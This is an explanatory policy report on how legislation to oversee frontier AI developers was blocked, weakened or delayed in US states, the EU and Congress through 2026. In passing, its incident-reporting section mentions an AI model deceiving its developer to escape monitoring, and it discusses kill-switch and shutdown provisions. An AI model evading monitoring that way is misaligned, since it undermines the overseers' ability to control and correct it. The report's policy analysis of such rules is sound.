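# Obstacles to democratic oversight of frontier AI developers

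## What oversight of frontier AI developers consists of and where it can stop

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, legislators, attorneys general and agencies in the United States and Europe have tried to place binding duties on these companies because they worry that the models could help someone build a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks without human supervision, or operate outside their developers' control. Some of these duties are now law, but many others failed or were weakened.

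Democratic oversight of frontier AI developers means supervision by elected officials, or by bodies answerable to them, with the power to make developers provide information or change their conduct. A government laboratory that can test a model only when the company agrees lacks that power, even if its staff are excellent.

Statutes have to define "most capable" in numbers. California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion), according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois adopted the same two thresholds.

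Outsiders cannot easily tell which developers have crossed the state laws' threshold of 10^26 training operations, because only the companies know their own training figures. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models were above the threshold as of May 2026. By those estimates, the state laws would cover only xAI and OpenAI. *Big tech, meet big oversight*, from the law firm McDonald Hopkins, predicts that the Illinois law will also affect Anthropic and Google. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to look for definitions that someone other than the developer can verify.

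### The tools, from weakest to strongest

The main oversight tools, from weakest to strongest, are published safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits, testing before release, liability, and the power to block a release. The order is rough, since a large damages award could hurt a company more than a short ban.

A safety framework is a developer's published document stating how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Under SB 53, a large developer must write one, publish it, review it every year and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make the model work) and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law does not set how safe a model must be. The company chooses its own thresholds, and the state can fine it for breaking its own promises, which gives it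 a reason to keep them vague. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* leaves slightly less room for vagueness because it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, where the California wording is only "approaches".

Companies must report incidents to the state within 15 days of discovery in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states shorten the limit to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in property damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count before anyone is harmed, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke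 it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, so voters will see only anonymised yearly summaries.

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted material, and the company publishes the report with redactions. The auditor checks whether the company has kept to the Act's rules on frameworks and whether its internal controls work, so a company could get a clean report even if its framework allows a great deal of risk.

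Pre-release testing can find dangers before the public is exposed to them. In the United States, this testing rests on agreements between the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. In the European Union, *Article 55* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers can do this testing themselves. Officials can also ask for access to run their own evaluations, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

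Liability, one of the strongest oversight tools, makes a company pay for harm after it has happened. The New York and Illinois laws give injured people no new right to sue, though they leave existing rights in place. SB 3444, a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would shield developers from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have to meet conditions that include publishing a safety protocol, which is one of the weakest oversight tools.

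The strongest oversight power is the power to keep a model off the market. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act does not require approval before release, so this is not a licensing system. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, but none of the three state laws includes it. New York and Illinois bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles licensing, but the statement contains names, addresses, owners and contacts. The specific penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day, about one minute's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

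### From draft to courtroom

Someone drafts a measure, a committee considers it, two chambers vote on it, and a governor or president signs it. An agency may then write detailed rules to implement the statute, which is called rulemaking. Officials then have to enforce the statute, and courts may have to decide whether to uphold it.

SB 53's sponsor introduced it on January 7, 2025, the California Senate passed it on May 28 and the Assembly on September 12, and it became law on September 29, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). New York's RAISE Act took longer. The legislature passed it in June 2025 and the governor signed it on December 19, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. But the governor had negotiated a "chapter amendment", a second bill to change the first, which legislators introduced in January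 2026 and the governor signed on March 27. The amendment repealed and replaced the article that the first bill had created, so both chambers had to vote twice.

Oversight can still fail after a law is signed. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may write rules and consider further reporting duties, but it is not required to add any. In all three states, the main fines depend on a lawsuit by the attorney general, so a law can go unenforced if the attorney general has other priorities. Those fines also apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, such as reporting incidents.

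The last stage is the courts, which can strike down all or part of a law. The drafters of the California and New York laws prepared for this by including severability clauses, which keep the rest of a law in force if a judge strikes down one part. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts, or displaces, it, so a later act of Congress could override what California has already enacted.

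### Why many veto points favour the status quo

A veto point is a stage at which one person or body can stop a measure. For example, a governor can veto a bill, and a committee chair can block one by never scheduling a hearing. Supporters have to win at every veto point, because a single loss stops the measure. If nothing passes, the existing law continues without anyone having to defend it in public.

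Some arithmetic shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose a bill must get through a committee, a first chamber, a second chamber, signature, rulemaking and a court challenge, and that it has an 80% chance at each. If the six stages are independent, its chance of surviving all of them is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8^6 ≈ 0.26

A bill that is likely to pass each stage would therefore still fail about three times in four. It would need roughly an 89% chance at each stage to have an even chance of passing them all.

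Real stages are not independent, so 26% is not an estimate for any actual bill. A governor's known support can win over wavering legislators, and a large majority in one chamber can influence the other. If a single factor decided all six stages, the chance of survival would be 80%. The calculation also assumes that the bill doesn't change. In practice, sponsors can improve their odds at the next stage by removing what opponents dislike most, and how much of the original bill has survived is then a matter of judgement.

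Veto points protect existing laws, including oversight laws. In 2025 Congress considered but dropped a ten-year ban on state AI legislation, which would have seriously threatened the state laws. Veto points also make laws harder to update. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions in SB 53, but only the legislature can change them, which requires a new bill to pass both chambers and go to the governor. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can bring a smaller model under its strictest rules by designating it.

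### What is binding in December 2026

Of the four laws that matter most, two bind companies now, and the other two, from New York and Illinois, begin to apply on January 1, 2027. The state dates below come from a comparison by the law firm DLA Piper (2026) and the text of the Illinois act.

| Law | Start date | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Safety framework; report with each new model; incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
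| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | Documentation and copyright policy; for the most powerful models also evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | 3% of global annual turnover |

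The European rules are the heaviest of the four. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, a 3% fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in any of the states. The EU's strictest duties begin at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The lower threshold covers about fifteen more models, according to Epoch AI figures cited by CSIS. The European Commission states that these duties apply to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. The EU's proposal to delay other parts of the Act does not directly affect the AI Office's powers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The AI Office has begun to use those powers and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests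 for information*.

The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on frontier developers, and the bills that would create one are still pending. Federal officials do have other powers. CSIS reports that on June 12, 2026, the government issued an export-control directive that cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The directive restricted who could use those models but gave no agency a standing duty to supervise the companies that make such models.

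### Blocked, weakened, delayed or replaced

A measure can stall in four ways. The first is that it is blocked before it becomes law, as when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. That earlier and much stricter bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down.

Legislators can weaken a measure by removing some of its strongest parts before it passes, as they did when they took mandatory outside evaluation out of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. They can also delay when a measure takes effect. The RAISE Act was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, 90 days after becoming law, but the amendment moved the date to January 1, 2027, giving developers more than nine extra months.

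Replacement is the hardest outcome to notice, because something is still announced. After Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026, the White House explored government review of the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, a senior adviser, spoke of models going through a process until they had "been proven safe". The June executive order set up a voluntary programme instead.

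A single measure can have more than one of these outcomes. The RAISE Act lost provisions and was delayed by months, but it still became law and carries fines. It is a success if we count statutes, though less clearly so if we compare its first draft with its last. Both approaches are useful because counting statutes alone misses most of what opponents achieve.

### When stopping a measure is the process working

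A measure that was stopped may not have deserved to pass. Legislatures have second chambers and vetoes so that someone can reject a bad or unfinished bill. When does stopping a measure mean that the democratic process is working as intended?

The SB 1047 veto is hard to call a procedural failure. Newsom is an elected official, used a power that the state constitution gives the governor, and published his reasons. The main reason that CSIS quotes is that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Newsom then commissioned an expert report and a year later signed SB 53, which had the same sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. Not all of SB 1047's critics were from industry, and experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too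 burdensome at the time.

The reasoning behind the veto is less convincing. SB 53 also sorts models by size, using the same 10^26 threshold, and adds a revenue test. Legislators considered a clause under which the attorney general would report to them on dangerous smaller developers, but dropped it. The 2025 law therefore still has the gap that Newsom pointed to in 2024. A defender of the veto could reply that a crude threshold does less damage in a law about disclosure than in one that can require a shutdown. That argument is reasonable, but it concerns the burden on companies rather than false security.

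The abandoned clause would have required a further vote of the legislature before the attorney general could bring smaller developers under the law. CSIS describes this as much slower than the European procedure, "albeit more democratic". An additional veto point can keep a decision with elected officials.

How a measure stopped matters because a governor's public veto gives the bill's sponsors an argument to answer in the next draft, and gives voters someone to blame if the argument was poor. When a bill dies because nobody scheduled a vote, the sponsors have no argument to answer and voters have no one to blame.

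## How bills stall in Congress

Most bills in Congress fail without being voted down. A bill normally goes to a committee first, and if the committee approves it, the chamber's leaders decide whether to give it time on the floor. In the Senate, it then usually needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Senators can skip these steps only if none of them objects. Any bill still unfinished when a two-year Congress ends lapses, and its sponsors have to start again. The current Congress ends in early January 2027.

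Congress left for the 2026 midterm elections without passing a law on frontier models, despite unusual encouragement to act. In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned about existential risks from their companies' products, and new bipartisan proposals followed within a week, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

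### Committees and who gets to write the bill

A committee can hold hearings on a bill, amend it in a session called a markup, and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The chair decides whether to hold a markup. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Saxena singles out a measure that would require developers of advanced AI to be transparent, report incidents and undergo outside audits.

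Several committees can claim jurisdiction over a bill on frontier AI, since the subject touches commerce, energy and national security. Sponsors have also chosen different departments to hold the new powers. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and assess the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, prefers the Commerce Department because its work would be "out in the open where the public can see it", as she put it in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The choice of department influences which committees have a say over a bill, and each additional committee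 is another place where it can be blocked.

One possible remedy is a new committee, but members disagree about whether it would speed up legislation. In September Senator Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana with a bill of his own, rejected the idea because another study could delay action further. Lieu has privately pitched a bipartisan select committee on AI to House Democratic leaders, Solender reports. Kennedy's complaint would be fair if a new committee could only hold hearings and write reports, because the existing committees would still control every bill. A committee with authority to draft legislation might save time by combining the competing proposals.

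### Floor time

The majority party's leaders control which bills reach the floor, and in September 2026 the Republicans who led both chambers had little interest in taking up AI safety bills. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police" and that the United States would lose its lead over China if AI development were halted. He signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess lasting until after Election Day.

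On September 16, Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer, both Democrats, led a bipartisan push for House leaders to act immediately (Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). House members can bypass the Speaker and force a vote if 218 of them sign a discharge petition, but this requires some members of the majority party to defy their leaders.

Senate leaders were less dismissive and cited a lack of time. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, said that talks were continuing but that he didn't see a solution advanced enough to get a vote. He pointed to the tight schedule and other priorities. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on their bill, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". According to Roll Call, several senators said Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at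 their policy lunch that week.

Time was short, and in June Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* already predicted that the long list of unfinished business would make an AI deal hard to reach. But leaders also choose which bills to fit in. On September 16, the day of Trahan and Beyer's appeal, the House passed a bill on how data centres affect energy costs, so it had time for at least one bill about the AI industry. It is more accurate to say that leaders gave frontier safety low priority than that the House had no time for it.

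### Sixty votes and the stalled Senate talks

The Senate has no general time limit on debate. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, so 41 senators can stop a bill that the other 59 support. Republicans held a majority in 2026 but fewer than 60 seats, so they needed Democratic votes to pass almost any AI law.

The most promising attempt to find those votes was a bill that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was writing with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. It built on their earlier bill about AI innovation and accountability, which got through committee in the previous Congress. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was also working on the new bill. By September 11 it was still the bill most likely to lead to action that year, but disagreements had resurfaced and the talks faced a difficult path, according to Gold (2026), in *Disagreements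 reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*.

The main dispute was over how far the bill should go. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the negotiations in mid-September, though she had given feedback earlier. She wanted strong federal standards with independent testing, and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Many Republicans wanted industry to take the lead. Thom Tillis of North Carolina had publicly disagreed with President Trump's description of AI fears as a "hoax", but he still thought that companies should first work out how to regulate themselves, and that Congress could then put some of those rules into law.

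On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the election, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Cruz said they did not yet have bipartisan agreement, so any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. He added that this frustrated him.

Cruz could perhaps have pushed a bill through his committee with Republican votes alone, since a committee needs only a simple majority, but the bill would probably have failed on the floor for lack of Democratic support. The Senate's 60-vote threshold therefore affects what happens in committee. The threshold can also block bills that would weaken oversight. Without it, the Republican majority could have passed a light-touch federal law on its own, possibly one that displaced stronger state laws.

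### One senator's objection

Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill in minutes, without a recorded vote, if no senator objects. The procedure suits uncontroversial business, but a senator with a contested bill may try it in the hope that nobody will object, or to make an opponent object in public. After an objection, the sponsor can still pursue the bill by the ordinary route through committee and floor.

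Kennedy put forward his AI Emergency Button Act on September 16. It would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a "kill switch", which the company, not the government, would decide when to use. He kept the bill narrow because he thought a larger AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too, according to Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026).

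Senator Rand Paul objected to the AI "kill switch" bill, arguing that an open-ended requirement could reach AI throughout the economy, including search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into their analysis of drug prescriptions. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports this exchange and Paul's offer of a study committee. The next day he told reporters that regulating a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor would be "crazy". He wanted Congress to hear from people in the industry first, according to a Fox News report in WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

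Paul's worry about breadth is reasonable, but the problem looks fixable. State laws already limit their duties to developers of very large models. A similar threshold would exempt a doctor's prescription software, even if the software ran on a frontier model whose developer had to maintain the switch. The Lieu–Moran bill in the House places its duty on the largest developers. It also goes further than Kennedy's bill because, according to Rep. Lieu, it gives the government emergency authority to order a shutdown.

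His complaint about procedure is harder to answer. Members would normally find and fix a badly drawn definition in hearings and markups, and unanimous consent skips both. Kennedy could reply that Congress had already had years to hold hearings and markups. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, met lawmakers and technology executives to draw up an AI roadmap, but no law on AI development resulted.

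On September 29, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The bill centred on an AI Safety Board and would have required access to models 45 days before their release. According to Warner's office, Senator Ted Cruz objected, which blocked the request (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026). The Senate passed two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the IRS.

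That month, Cruz said an AI bill needed bipartisan agreement before it could advance. Passing Warner's bill would also have bypassed Cruz's own negotiations. On the same day, the White House and AI companies signed a voluntary accord, which made it easier to argue that a statute could wait.

Warner's position had shifted somewhat before he made the September request. In July he had introduced the Secure AI Development Act, a framework that would require government testing before deployment but keep incident reporting voluntary, according to Curi's *Inside Sen. Mark Warner’s AI plan* (2026). He was also running for re-election and had made AI a defining issue of his campaign. A blocked request can help a candidate, so the request is weak evidence that he expected the bill to pass.

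Cruz used the same power again on September 30 against a bill by Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes. Cruz alone blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill had little to do with frontier developers, but both this case and Paul's objection to Kennedy suggest that party loyalty was not the only thing behind these objections, since the sponsor and the objector were both Republicans each time.

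### What the midterms changed

Election years leave less time for every other step in passing a bill. Warner expected Congress to be away from the start of October until after the November 3 election, so the warnings from AI company employees had come about a month before members went home to campaign. Congress can still pass a bill in the lame-duck session, while departing members remain in office, but only a few weeks are left before unfinished bills lapse, and the bill must compete for floor time with every other postponed priority.

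*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and take over in January 2027. They will then choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. Cruz will lose the Commerce chairmanship, and Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, would ordinarily be next in line. Lieu proposed creating a select committee if Democrats won the House, so his party's leaders can now take up the proposal.

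Other veto points remain. With 51 senators, Democrats would need nine Republicans to end debate. Any senator, including Cruz and Paul, can still object to unanimous consent. President Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. That may not be his final position, since Hashim and colleagues say one of the new Democratic bills would in effect formalise what his administration already does.

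The winners do not all agree with each other either. As early as March, Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reported divisions among Democrats, including one between Warner and two prominent figures on the left, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

### The three bills on the table in December

Sponsors had put forward three serious frontier AI bills by December 4, 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table follows Hashim and colleagues' comparison, but the names of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors come from their own announcement, Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

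| Bill | Who tests models | Power to block | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A model needs approval before release | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block release and issue emergency orders | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |

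The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced the first version on July 23 with five original cosponsors, including Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Republican from Florida. Its requirements depended on the developer's size and included risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan's revision drops that override, and Obernolte is not formally on the new bill, though she says they are still talking. The two changes may be connected, because the sponsors had presented uniform national rules as a way to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

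Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, which none of the three state laws includes. Schiff, a Democrat from California, had argued in September for a law requiring independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Both his bill and Trahan's rely on outside organisations, and somebody has to make sure that those organisations are competent and independent. Government evaluators would answer more directly to elected officials, but the government would have to recruit enough of them.

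The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before public release, and models would have to meet government safety standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues describe such a rule only for this bill. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, could also require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Most provisions would start only after 18 months.

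Its sponsors present it more modestly. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections and says the emergency power is for serious and immediate danger. Maloy, a Republican from Utah, emphasises clear rules for companies and room for her state to set safeguards. Republicans who value state authority have a reason to support federal standards of this kind, and the sponsors will need more of them. The sponsors released an outline on November 19 and said they were still taking advice on the text, in coordination with the committees of jurisdiction. The current Congress is about to end, so members will almost certainly have to reintroduce all three bills in January.

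### Disagreement or procedure?

A rival explanation is that members of Congress disagree about what to do, and the procedures only reveal that disagreement. Plenty of evidence supports this. Lawmakers were "all over the map" even within their own parties, according to Touchberry's *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (2026). Kennedy said Senate Republicans had "no appetite" to do anything on AI. Some safety advocates also opposed the first FRONTIER Act. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group says the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

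The collapse of the Senate talks fits this explanation best. Klobuchar and Cruz had the majority leader's support, and Cruz controlled the committee's agenda. Nobody used an obscure rule to stop them, but the negotiators could not agree on how strict the bill should be. However, they needed 60 votes, and 51 senators might have found a compromise that 60 could not, though it might have been weaker than safety advocates wanted.

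Disagreement explains less about why the eleven House bills stalled. Each had enough support to clear a committee, but the full House never got to vote on it. The unanimous consent cases are even weaker evidence of what senators think, because the procedure gives the same result whether one senator opposes a bill or 60 do. Kennedy's bill may have been very unpopular or had a comfortable majority. Without a recorded vote, neither he nor voters can find out who opposed it.

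Disagreement seems to explain better than procedure why Congress passed no broad frontier AI law in 2026. Procedure better explains why narrower bills never came to a vote and why so few members had to take a public position. The new Congress could provide better evidence if Democratic leaders schedule a vote to end debate on one of the three bills. A bill with 55 votes would fail because of the 60-vote threshold, but one with only 40 would fail even under majority rule.

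## How state bills were weakened before becoming law

State legislatures have been more willing than Congress to vote on frontier AI bills. California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all passed both chambers by wide margins. But Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the other two became law only after requirements for outside audits, a ban on dangerous releases, or both were removed. Successive versions of the bills show what legislators took out and when, and sometimes at whose request.

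### SB 1047 between April and August 2024

In its final form, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 had no revenue threshold for developers. It applied to any model that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also applied to models that a company made by fine-tuning, or further training, a covered model with enough computing, at a cost of over $10 million.

An early version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), from April 16, was stricter. It would have barred developers from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, could use its hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers would have had to certify their compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office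 called the Frontier Model Division. A court could have ordered a company to delete a model and its weights.

At least one amendment strengthened the bill by closing a loophole. The April text let a developer claim a "limited duty exemption" from most of the rules by judging, before training, that its model would be no more capable than one already known to be harmless. That summer the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed removing the exemption, and the final bill does not contain it.

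Most of the concessions on SB 1047 came in August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin, a lawyer at one of the groups behind the bill, lists them. Wiener cut the Frontier Model Division from the bill and gave its main tasks to an existing agency, under a nine-member board. He removed the penalty of perjury and the explicit mention of deletion. He also limited fines on developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

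The amendment that may have mattered most replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Under the April text, a developer's safety protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the model would have no hazardous capability, or that safeguards would prevent critical harm. The August text required the developer to take the care that a reasonable person would take, a standard courts already use in negligence cases. That standard concerns how a company behaved, so a careful developer could comply even if its model later contributed to a disaster.

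Other August amendments improved the bill. They dropped the April version's requirements that developers publish a uniform price list, which had little to do with catastrophes, and specify their tests before training, when nobody could know which tests the finished model would need. They also required developers to publish safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions.

As passed by both chambers, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was still stricter than any frontier AI law a state has enacted since. Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, ensure it could shut the model down and write a safety protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model, or use it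 internally for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. An independent auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and the attorney general could sue for damages as well as fines.

The concessions do not seem to have won votes. The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May and the milder text 30–9 in August. The Assembly vote was 48–16.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, but his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) accepted much of the case for a law. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, rejected the view that the state had no role in national security risks, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

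His best-known objection was that a law aimed at the largest models could give a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing and that could keep pace with them.

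The point about context applies to some risks more than others. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends heavily on who uses it and how. But if a general-purpose model can help design a pathogen, the danger comes from its capabilities, even if most customers use it to draft emails. A law about catastrophic misuse therefore has to apply to the model itself.

The bill was more adaptable than Newsom implied, because a state agency would have updated its computing thresholds every year from 2027. However, the agency could not have added measures other than computing power. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics made the narrower complaint that the law might therefore miss smaller models that reached dangerous capabilities through more efficient training. SB 53, which Newsom signed, is less adaptable than the earlier bill because the agency can only recommend a new threshold to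 the legislature.

In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi replied that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. This understates the bill, which would also have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, even if they had followed their policy perfectly. Opponents had reason to take that clause seriously.

### SB 53 and the governor's experts

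After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Li, a prominent AI researcher, had lobbied against SB 1047. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill.

The draft report's principles were close to parts of the vetoed bill, SB 1047. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) calls this resemblance perhaps the most surprising thing about the report. The experts favoured disclosure of risks and the steps taken to reduce them, publication of pre-release test results, mandatory incident reports, whistleblower protections, and a way to adapt thresholds over time. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reprints a letter in which the new bill's sponsors match these recommendations to the bill's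 clauses and sum up the report's approach as "trust but verify".

SB 53 was a much smaller bill, mainly protecting whistleblowers, when the California Senate passed it 37–0 in May 2025. Wiener rewrote it in early July, after the report came out, to require developers to publish safety protocols, issue a report with each new model and report incidents. He ended one message announcing the changes with the words "No liability". The Senate's unanimous vote came before the safety rules were added, so it doesn't show what senators thought of them.

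On July 16 an Assembly committee approved California's AI safety bill 9–0 after adding mandatory third-party audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The audits would not have started until 2030, and legislators had removed them by September. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) states that legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers. The final figure of $500 million was partly a response to requests from the tech industry, according to Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties with AI Bill*, which cites Politico.

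Another late change removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The sponsors' letter still praises this power. The enacted law did less on both audits and adaptable thresholds than the governor's experts had recommended.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the main parts of SB 1047 that SB 53 left out: the shutdown capability, the duties before training, the yearly audits, the 72-hour reporting deadline and the fines tied to computing costs. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) also contains less obvious reductions. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, but SB 53 requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. SB 1047's whistleblower rules would also have covered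 contractors and unpaid advisers, while the new protections in SB 53 cover only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. Other workers must rely on older, more general state law.

A few changes made the legislation stricter. The July draft defined a catastrophe as harm to more than 100 people, and the final law lowered this to 50. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. SB 53 also allows fines before anyone is hurt, including up to $1 million for failing to publish a safety framework, whereas SB 1047, after its August amendments, had no fine for violations that caused neither harm nor an imminent threat.

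The Assembly passed the final text 57–7 and the Senate approved it 29–8, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and called it a blueprint for other states.

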